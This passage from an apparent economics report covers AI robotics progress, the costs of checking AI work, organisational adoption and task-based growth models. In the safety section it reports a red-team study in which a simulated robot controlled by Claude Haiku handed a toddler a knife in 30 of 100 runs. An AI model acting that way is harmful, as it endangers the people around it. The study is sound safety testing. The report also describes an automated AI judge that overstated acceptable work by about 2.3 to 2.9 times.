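General-purpose language models caused much of the change. They now hold the top two places on Playground's index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Vonk also reports that Anthropic's results for simulated robotics rose from 27.6% with Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's account of Fable 5.2 controlling real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

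Anthropic says the model improved even on robotics tasks it was not explicitly trained for. This is evidence against the second premise, because in this case a missing ability seems to have come partly from general progress. It also supports the data explanation of Moravec's paradox over the evolutionary one, since skills learned elsewhere appear to have made up for some of the shortage of robot data.

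A language model can control a robot at several levels. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) covered methods ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions, on robots that included an arm and a four-legged machine. A model can also write a program in advance that controls the robot without the model's further involvement. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a test of this kind of preparation, in which each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid. The model can carry only its notes and code into ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

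Writing a program in advance partly avoids the problem that models respond slowly. Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answers on the Artificial Analysis index. Models respond faster at lower settings, but a robot has only a fraction of a second to react when a glass slips. In an experiment with robot dogs, Anthropic found that people steering by hand could nudge a beach ball back to its starting point after some practice. Claude could place the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. The task requires seeing that the ball has drifted and immediately correcting the next push, which people do very well.

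Specialised robots already do paid work such as manufacturing goods, driving passengers and patrolling battlefields, as Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. Each does one kind of work in a setting that suits it. General-purpose robots have yet to reach human speed even on simple chores. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil expected AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed during 2027.

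Playground's projection also implies that cost will remain an obstacle for a while. If the pace since September continues, by late 2027 the best system would complete 90% of the hardest tasks on one prominent test with real robots. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. That would pay a worker earning $22 an hour for a little over half an hour, so the robot would be expensive for any chore a person finishes in five minutes.

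Safety is another obstacle. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first in written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so failure rates in ordinary use would be lower. But a model that knows toddlers shouldn't have knives can still hand one over if it doesn't recognise what it is seeing.

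Past forecasts about robots are a reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. The recent gains are better grounded than those predictions because they have been measured, but much of the measured performance is in simulation.

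This matters for the 54% of US wages that people earn in jobs they can't do from home. Playground's threshold of four successes in five is reasonable for research, but a waiter who dropped every fifth plate would soon lose the job. Physical mistakes, such as a broken plate, are also often harder to undo than mistakes in a spreadsheet. Companies have to build, power and repair each robot, while they can copy software almost for free. Physical jobs will therefore probably be automated later than remote ones, but the lag may be shorter than Moravec's paradox suggests, because the general models that are improving at office work are now improving at controlling robots too.

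## Checking AI work and fitting it into organisations

The cost comparisons so far leave out two expenses. Someone has to check whether the AI's work is good enough to use, and someone has to connect the system to the employer's files, software and procedures before it can do the work.

### When handing over a task pays

Suppose one attempt by AI costs *a*, checking the result costs *v*, and a person would do the task for *h*. The AI's work is acceptable with probability *p*. When it isn't, a person does the task from scratch. Without AI the employer pays *h*. With AI, the average cost is

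*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

which is less than *h* only if

*p* × *h* > *a* + *v*

In other words, the human work that AI saves on average must be worth more than the attempt and the check together.

Most of the numbers come from the Remote Labor Index, a test made of freelance projects. Here *h* is $600, roughly the average price of a project, and *a* is $150, the most that Claude Fable 5 could spend on one. Nobody has published a figure for checking, so this example assumes $60, which buys a little under three hours at the freelancers' average rate. To save money, *p* would have to exceed 210/600, or 35%, but Fable 5 achieved 15.8%. A client who tried Fable 5 first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would have paid about $715 per project on average instead of $600.

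The $150 was a budget cap, not the average spent, but a lower figure would probably not have changed the answer. At a success rate of 15.8%, AI saves $95 of human work per project and checking costs $60, so Fable 5 would have had to cost less than $35 per project to save money.

Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, which is above the threshold. Under the same assumptions, a client would pay about $562 per project, saving 6%.

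The formula gives failed work no value, though it is often partly usable. If each rejected attempt had still saved the freelancer a quarter of the job, Fable 5 would have saved $221 of human work per project, slightly more than the $210 it cost. This may be one reason people find AI worth using on work it seldom finishes.

The cost of checking matters more as AI gets cheaper. This is the success rate AI needs on a $600 task:

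| Cost of checking | If an attempt costs $150 | If an attempt is free |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 35% | 10% |
| $200 | 58% | 33% |
| $400 | 92% | 67% |

An employer can also skip the check and accept the failures that get through. If each of those costs *L*, skipping is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *h*) is less than *v*. For example, if an unnoticed failure costs $5,000, the AI would have to succeed more than 98.6% of the time before skipping the $60 check saves money. If an unnoticed failure costs less than redoing the work, as with a clumsy internal memo, checking never saves money.

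Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a more general rule. They add the risks of unreliable work, breaking regulations and damaging the firm's reputation to the cost of using AI, so a person can be cheaper overall even when AI is cheaper to run. In the simplest version of their model, the firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper once risk is included. A small fall in AI's cost can therefore move all of a firm's work of one kind from people to AI at once. They prove this from assumptions about costs and don't test it on real firms.

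### An automated judge that was too generous

Paying people to judge every project in the Remote Labor Index is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent instead. The agent opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications, inspected both as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's version.

The team set the judge's strictness on four older systems. People had accepted 3.3% of those systems' work, and after tuning, the judge accepted about 3%. The team then gave it work from two newer models:

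| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge's agreement with people on older models is weak evidence of its accuracy, since the team tuned it to agree. Its errors on newer models are large enough to make it useless for approving work. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while people accepted 15. A firm that relied on it would therefore have sent out at least 28 projects that a client would have rejected, and at most 15 that a client would have accepted.

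The Center for AI Safety blames the AI judge's weak computer skills. To inspect a 3D model or a video project, a judge has to open it in professional software and navigate the program, which AI agents still do poorly. An AI judge is therefore likely to miss the same things an AI worker gets wrong. For example, a judge that looked only at GPT-5.5's picture of the redesigned bathroom would have missed the misshapen 3D model.

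The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress. An AI critic also improved the work when it reviewed drafts during a project. Missed faults matter less when reviewing a draft than when approving the final version, because a critic that finds half the faults is still useful.

This weakness in AI judges may not last. Agents' scores on computer-use tests rose quickly during 2026, and a judge built on a newer model might open the 3D file. But the models doing the work are also improving, and their remaining faults may become harder to spot. On GDPval, where most of the output is documents and spreadsheets, OpenAI's automated grader came much closer to human experts, agreeing with them about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

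### Catalini, Hui and Wu on the cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the gap between doing work and checking it will widen. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do nearly everything people can. Their model gives each task two costs:

- The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, including the firm's own data.
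- The cost of verifying it is the checker's wage multiplied by the time until a mistake shows, divided by the checker's experience.

Computing power is part of the formula for the cost of automating a task, but not the formula for the cost of checking it. As computers get cheaper, AI can therefore attempt more tasks at almost no cost, while checking them stays about as expensive as before. Experienced people check faster but also earn more, so hiring them may not lower the bill.

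Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent. In the model, this delay is a cost even when the checker is doing something else, because the firm is exposed to the mistake until someone finds it.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
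| AI can't do it cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Only AI work in the safe industrial zone adds to useful output in the model. In the runaway risk zone, a firm saves money by using AI without checking it, and other people bear part of the cost when it goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI checkers to give false confidence there, because a checker trained on the same material as the worker has the same blind spots. The Center for AI Safety's judge is an example, although the weakness it shared with the worker was in using software.

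The argument fits the order in which people adopted AI. The first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. It also fits mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean and an expert needs to spend very little time on it.

The model's weak point is the assumption that computing power can't lower the cost of checking. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes this as a limit set by biology. But software already does some checking that people used to do, such as running thousands of tests on a program overnight. Catalini and colleagues partly deal with this by counting a check as ordinary work, not verification, once a machine can do it. They also accept that better tools for monitoring agents could push back the limit. How fast the gap grows therefore depends on how many checks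 software can take over, which the model can't predict.

Managers also rarely check everything an employee does. They check a sample, and check less as the employee builds up a track record. The same method would reduce *v* for AI if past performance predicts future performance. But AI models keep changing. OpenAI replaced its best model after eleven weeks this autumn, and the old model's record may not predict how well the new one performs.

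Organisations also need a supply of people who can check AI work. People usually learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it for years, and firms hand those parts to AI first. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They suggest simulated practice as a replacement, with AI helping people gain experience faster.

### What an organisation has to change

Even work that passes the check may need preparation that costs more than the computing. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices shows what is involved:

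| Change | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Access to data and systems | Connect the agent to email, contracts and the accounting software |
| Permissions | Decide how much it may pay without asking anyone |
| Responsibility for errors | Name who answers for a payment to a fraudster |
| Regulation | Keep the records that tax and audit rules require |
| Workflow | Send only the invoices that don't match an order to a person |
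| Training | Teach the accounts staff to handle exceptions and spot the agent's mistakes |

Most of these are one-off costs, which a firm can spread over every use of the agent. If the preparation costs *F* and the firm uses the agent *n* times, handing over the task saves money when *p* × *h* is greater than *a* + *v* + *F*/*n*. At Fable 5.2's estimated saving of $38 per project, a firm that spent $50,000 on preparation would need more than 1,300 projects to get its money back. A large firm could have that many, but a small design studio would not.

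Changing the workflow usually matters more than connecting the software, because putting AI's steps next to each other lets one check cover them all.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), classes 6% of respondents as high performers, meaning that they credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group has only 92 people, and firms that profit from AI also have more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey sells advice on such reorganisations.

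### The productivity J-curve

Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that new technologies raise productivity late largely because they require this kind of preparation. They called this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs past its starting point.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. In the first year, it moves ten of them to connecting AI agents, rewriting procedures and training colleagues. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured output per employee falls by 10%. The ten have also created a better way of working, which is valuable, but accountants and statistical offices mostly don't count it as output.

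Three years later the 100 employees, now working with the agents, produce $11.5 million, and measured productivity is 15% above its starting level. This overstates that year's improvement, because the new procedures contribute to output but aren't counted as an input. The statistics therefore understate the firm's productivity while it invests and overstate it once the investment raises output.

Catalini and colleagues connect the curve to the exposure estimates from the OpenAI-led team, which separated tasks that a language model can speed up by itself from tasks that need additional software or organisational changes. The great majority of exposed tasks were in the second group, so firms can expect to spend a lot before they see most of the benefit.

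Low productivity this year could mean that a firm is in the dip of the J-curve or that its investment has failed. Evidence of a later rise would be firms that reorganised early becoming more productive than similar firms that did not. The McKinsey figures are a first hint of this, but they are self-reported and cover a single point in time.

### How many firms use agents, and why projects stop

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The survey represents all US businesses, most of which are small. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), gives 18% for the winter months, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures cover any kind of AI, not just agents.

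In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The survey therefore describes large companies much better than typical ones.

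Among respondents from large organisations, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This gap would be expected if preparation is a large one-off cost, although large firms also have more technical staff, which could help explain it. Use within any single function is still low. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

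Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had affected their firm's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Checking AI work may explain part of this gap. Among middle managers and individual staff, 47% reported at least one bad effect of using AI at work, such as stress, mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

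Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports a finding that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had restricted AI use because of running costs. The price of a token has fallen, but the number of tokens that firms use has risen faster.

Firms also hesitate to let agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes two surveys in which the news site VentureBeat questioned organisations with autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they let some changes go into live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. In August, 56% said so. A fall this large in one month may partly reflect different respondents, but it doesn't support the idea that trust rises automatically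 as models improve.

### Two deployments at one company

Every is a company of almost 30 people that publishes a newsletter, makes AI software and does consulting. Shipper's *After Automation* describes how the company tried to automate everything it could. One deployment worked, but the company had to scale back another.

Fin, an agent that answers customers by chat and email, was the one that worked. In one week in May 2026 it took part in 65% of Every's 202 support conversations and closed 81 (40% of the total) without a human. Every's customer service manager now spends less time on basic requests and more on difficult cases and on improving the system. Support suits the delegation formula because similar questions recur and one set-up serves every customer. Customers also do some of the checking, because they can write again if their problem persists. But some may give up instead, so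 the closed conversations may include unsolved problems.

Every also gave each employee a personal agent, but soon went back to agents that serve a team or the whole company. The personal agents needed a lot of upkeep, and they went stale when their users lost interest. In the formula, *n* was too small, because the upkeep of each agent benefited one person instead of a whole team.

Even the shared agents need a group of engineers to maintain them. One of Every's systems for making PowerPoint presentations has 24 sets of instructions and 18 scripts, and each presentation costs $62 in tokens. Shipper concludes that people have to set the goal before an agent starts and judge the result when it finishes.

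Shipper goes further and argues that automation creates more work for experts. When operations staff can write code with AI, engineers have to review it. By mid-May 2026 the open-source agent project OpenClaw had received 44,469 proposed code changes, including 12,430 since the start of April. Kubernetes, one of the most popular open-source projects, received about 5,200 in the whole of 2022. These figures support Catalini and colleagues' claim that output grows faster than people's capacity to check it. They are weaker support for Shipper's prediction that the jobs will never disappear, because AI might also learn to do the reviewing. Shipper's company, Every, also earns money by advising firms on working with AI.

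### Missing ability or slow management

Patel rejects the view that organisations are the main obstacle. In June 2025 Patel wrote that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers were too stodgy. By December Patel was dismissing slow adoption as an explanation, calling it "cope", an excuse for the models' missing abilities.

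The argument rests on a comparison with hiring. Companies hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell in advance who is good and bad hires are expensive. An AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other AI workers there had learned. Once a firm had vetted one copy, it could start as many more as it liked. Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them.

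The delegation formula gives one way to test this. When *p* × *h* is less than *a* + *v*, even perfect management can't make the task worth handing over. This was true of whole freelance projects in July 2026, when using Fable 5 would have cost a client about $115 more than not using it. For work like this, Patel was right that the obstacle was missing ability. Once *p* × *h* is larger, as it seems to be for Fable 5.2, the cost and speed of preparation start to matter. Management can therefore become the main obstacle in one kind of work while missing ability is still the obstacle in another.

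AI companies' own use of agents also supports Patel's view. Patel noted in November that Anthropic had reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months before. In one summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000. Adoption can be very fast when the agents are good enough. But these firms build the agents, control their own systems and employ people who can check code, so they had already done most of the preparation.

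Firms can buy nearly the same models, but their results vary widely. In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents credit AI with a large effect on profit, while most report none. Model ability alone can't explain that difference. Some of it comes from the kind of work each firm does, but some must come from how firms use the models. Tinkoff's team concludes that the limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb.

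The stronger version of Patel's claim is that capable agents would do the integration themselves. This is plausible for part of the list. An agent could write the connection to the accounting software, draft the new procedure and prepare training for the staff. The engineers at Every do this kind of work because current agents lack the ability to keep themselves running. A new employee would not need 18 scripts to make Every's presentations.

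However able an AI agent is, it needs the firm's permission to spend the firm's money, and a person or company has to answer for any losses. The law may also require a named professional to sign off on the work. Skilled immigrants face these problems less because contracts, references, insurance and courts already exist for human workers, but even they may have to wait for a licence to practise medicine or law.

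Copying also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a thousand copies of a model may all pay the same fraudulent invoice on the same day, whereas one employee's bad habit affects only that person's work. A careful firm would therefore ask for more evidence before giving an AI the authority it gives a new employee, at least until insurers and courts have some experience of such losses.

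## How the tasks left over limit total output

Suppose a firm has dealt with checking, permissions and liability, and AI now does half of its work without help. Output still depends on the half that people do, so it doesn't automatically double, and the same is true of a whole economy. The third premise, that the missing abilities limit what the other abilities can produce, is about how strong this effect is. Economists study the effect with a model in which all output requires many tasks.

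### Dividing work between people and machines

In the task model, each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it more cheaply. Suppose a video editor earns $30 an hour and trims three clips an hour, while software costs $2 an hour and trims one clip every two hours. A clip costs $10 from the editor and $4 from the software, so the software gets the task even though it is six times slower. A task is automated when a machine becomes the cheaper option. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, separates two effects of this switch. It lowers costs, which raises productivity, and it takes work away from the people who used to do the task.

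How much total output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to the others, producers use only about 3% less of it relative to the others. When σ is close to 0, tasks must be combined in nearly fixed proportions, so ten times as much footage yields almost no more finished videos if the amount of editing stays the same. When σ is above 1, producers can get by with very little of one task if they have enough of another.

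The usual formula for total output *Y* starts from the output *y* of each task:

*Y* = [average of *y*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ below 1, the first exponent is negative. A task with an enormous output then adds almost nothing to the average, while a task with a tiny output makes the average large and *Y* small. Total output therefore depends mostly on the tasks with the smallest outputs. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot yet do and that limits the output of all the tasks around it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

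### The ceiling

The formula limits how much AI can add while some tasks still need people. Assume all tasks have equal weight and people do all of them at first.

1. People put one unit of work into every task, so *Y* is 1.
2. AI takes over a share *f* of the tasks and does them in unlimited amounts at no cost. With σ below 1, these tasks now add zero to the average.
3. The workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) units of work.
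4. The average is now (1 − *f*) × (1/(1 − *f*))^((σ − 1)/σ), which simplifies to (1 − *f*)^(1/σ). Raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives *Y* = (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

If the workers can't move, because they lack the skills or live in the wrong place, step 3 doesn't happen. Each remaining task still gets one unit of work, and *Y* is only (1 − *f*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). The table gives the factor by which output rises in each case.

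| Share of tasks AI does | σ near 0: workers move / stay | σ = 0.3: workers move / stay | σ = 0.5: workers move / stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 / 1 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 4 / 2 |
| 90% | 10 / 1 | 27 / 2.7 | 100 / 10 |
| 99% | 100 / 1 | 720 / 7.2 | 10,000 / 100 |

These are upper limits, because no real AI is free and unlimited, but they are high. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow tenfold, so even under the strictest version of the model, AI that does 90% of tasks could transform the economy.

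Most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by at most 27, and automating nine-tenths of the rest raises that limit by another factor of 27. A forecaster who assumes AI will soon do 99% of tasks will therefore expect a much larger economy than one who assumes 90%, even though both think AI will do nearly everything.

Output depends just as much on whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If tasks can barely substitute for one another (σ near 0) and those workers stay idle, AI that does 90% of tasks for free adds almost nothing to output, because the other 10% get no more work than before.

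Jones and Tonetti apply the version in which displaced workers don't move to other jobs to the US economy. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, half of the two-thirds that goes to labour, and calculate how much GDP would rise if AI did all of it in unlimited amounts. With σ at 0.3, the rise would be about 18%. If the displaced workers doubled the labour in the remaining jobs, it would be about 48%. If firms also doubled the stock of machines and buildings, it would be about 140%. Retraining and investment therefore account for most of the possible gain, and both take years.

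By the same method, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of it. This probably underestimates what AI programmers could do, since the calculation holds the list of automated tasks fixed, while new software can also automate tasks outside the software industry.

### Why economists think σ is low

Nobody can observe σ between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. A review of many such studies finds an average of 0.3, while two recent papers estimate between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures should be too high for σ, because they also reflect firms giving machines more tasks when wages rise. σ measures how easily tasks replace each other when the division of tasks between workers and machines stays the same.

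Spending on computers also suggests that the tasks left over limit output. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times as productive.

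The comparison with computers may be misleading, though. Computers may have stayed a small share of income partly because people had to operate them and decide what to do with them, however fast the machines were. AI agents increasingly make some of those decisions.

### When quality multiplies

The ceiling depends on how much work each task gets, but poor quality in one task can also limit output, however much work goes into it. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models this effect and takes its name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though the shuttle's thousands of other components were sound.

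In the O-ring model, a product's value is proportional to the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. A quality of 0.95 can mean that a worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or that the worker always reduces the product's value by 5%. Small shortfalls in quality compound across tasks, as errors do over the steps of a long project. Quantity can't substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

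A weak worker therefore does more damage where everyone else is good. Kremer used this to explain why firms with excellent staff pay the most to fill the last post with someone equally good. By the same reasoning, an AI agent slightly worse than a professional might suit a small client with a modest project, but a leading firm would lose more from the same shortfall.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on each of the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the algebra. Quality is proportional to time, and a worker with *h* hours and *n* tasks gives each task *h*/*n* hours. After AI takes over *k* tasks, each remaining task gets *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours.

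In one example, a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. AI does any task at quality 2, the level the worker reaches in two hours.

| Tasks AI does | Hours the worker spends on each remaining task | Output (the four qualities multiplied) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | |
| 1 | 2.67 | 37.9 | +21.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | +26.1 |
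| 3 | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| 4 | None | 16 | −48 |

The size of these gains is unrealistic, since a tax return doesn't become twice as good when someone spends twice as long on it. But the pattern explains why AI can raise output even when it is worse than the worker. If AI's quality were 1, giving it one task would still raise output from 16 to about 19, because the worker would do the other three better.

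Automating several tasks together can also be profitable when automating just one is not. If automating each task cost the firm the equivalent of 23 units of output, automating one would lose money and automating two would make a small profit, so the firm would automate both or neither.

The last task is the hardest to automate. By then the worker spends the whole day on it and achieves quality 8, so AI would have to be four times as good as the worker was at the start to keep output from falling. However, automating the last task saves the worker's entire wage, so a firm may accept a drop in output.

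Imas uses this to argue that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk than their exposure suggests. A firm considering a $10 million investment to automate one task gains much more if that is the only task left in a job than if a person must still do 19 others. A long-haul lorry driver mainly has one task, driving safely from one place to another, while a management consultant has seven or eight that depend on each other. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that people in jobs like the consultant's may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

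Employment also depends on how much more of the product people want. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the remaining 10%. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents could spend longer on strategy, and cheaper legal work might attract new clients. But if clients want no more legal work than before, firms will need fewer lawyers.

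### Steps that AI must do together

As with marking, trimming and assembling clips, AI saves more time when its steps follow one another, because one check covers them all. The model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* calls such a run of steps a chain. If a person's check of the last step shows that the chain has failed, the AI starts again. When the check takes *t* minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the chain takes an average of *t*/(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …) minutes of human time. In one of the paper's examples, with its units of time read as minutes, a job has three steps:

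| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check AI's attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% |
| Second | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% |
| Third | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes of human time. If AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds only about 26% of the time, but each failure takes only four minutes to check, so the average is 15.6 minutes of human time. AI does the second step, which it is bad at, because stopping for a person to do it would remove the time saved on the first.

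The example assumes that failed attempts cost nothing and that the person always spots a failure. On difficult work, an attempt by one of the best models can cost tens of dollars, and some faults show up only years later. Both problems make long chains of unreliable steps less attractive than the example suggests.

Another of the paper's examples has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the steps AI does well alternate with the ones it does badly, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does well are adjacent, AI does both with a single check, and the job takes about 24 minutes.

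Better AI can also abruptly change the best way to arrange work. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the model's quality passes 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. It then uses AI for the easier step, and for both steps only once quality passes about 0.92. Between these two thresholds, each improvement brings a smaller gain than the last.

There is some evidence that firms already behave this way. The paper combines exposure scores with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and takes the order of steps partly from documented business processes. People used AI for consecutive steps far more often than they would by chance. They were more likely to use it for the same kind of step when they also used it for the neighbouring steps. Where the exposed steps were scattered, people used AI for fewer of them. Neighbouring steps often use the same files and software, which might explain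 part of the pattern.

### Why exposure scores mislead

An exposure score adds up a job's tasks one at a time, so both orders of the four steps above score 50%, even though AI does half of the steps in one order and none in the other.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when the quality of each task affects the value of the others. The scores can also understate losses. Lorry driving has little exposure to language models, but the job could disappear once autonomous driving works on long routes. Firms may also redraw jobs after automating part of them, for instance by splitting a radiologist's remaining work between a clinician and a specialist who monitors the AI. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that ignoring such changes can bias estimates in either direction, so researchers can't correct the scores just by raising or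 lowering them.

The widely used 2023 scores have further problems. They reflect what a model could do in early 2023, and Lund and colleagues calculate that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 26% since. They also rely on the US government's descriptions of jobs. When three newer models regraded the tasks, their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. Judgment and relationships matter a lot in these jobs, and policymakers most need reliable figures for them.

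Some researchers have tried to improve the scores. One study that Lund's team reviewed combined five measures and explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, far more than any single measure did. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) lowers the score of any activity where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or an injury, although small open models did most of the scoring. These changes make the scores better at showing where AI might be used, but the scores still don't show which tasks will hold back the rest.

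### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known attempt to get from exposure to national productivity is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity, meaning the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years. The calculation multiplies a few numbers:

1. AI could help with tasks that account for about 19.9% of the economy.
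2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, which leaves about 4.6%.
3. On those tasks, AI would save about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total would fall by about 14.4%.
4. The gain is therefore 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over the whole decade.

That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments behind the savings figure mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in the calculation, since bottlenecks hardly matter when a small part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper.

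The ten-year period ends in 2034, so nobody can yet say whether the result is right, but some inputs look dated. The exposure figure comes from the 2023 scores. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost of using language models has since fallen fast.

The savings figure is better supported for AI that assists people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. But the figure doesn't apply to AI that does a task alone. If AI did the same 4.6% of tasks for free and the workers moved to other tasks, the ceiling formula with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

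Other economists have reached a similar number by a different route. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as the effect of assistants like those of 2023 on the work they could profitably help with then. We can infer little from it about agents that take over whole tasks, which the tests of 2026 increasingly measure.

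### Slow acceleration or explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the larger effects from history. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research to list the tasks in several US industries and in private business as a whole, and to judge what share of them machines did in each decade. For private business, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

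They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Growth came mainly from giving machines more tasks. Improving machines on the same tasks soon stops helping much, because the other tasks hold back output.

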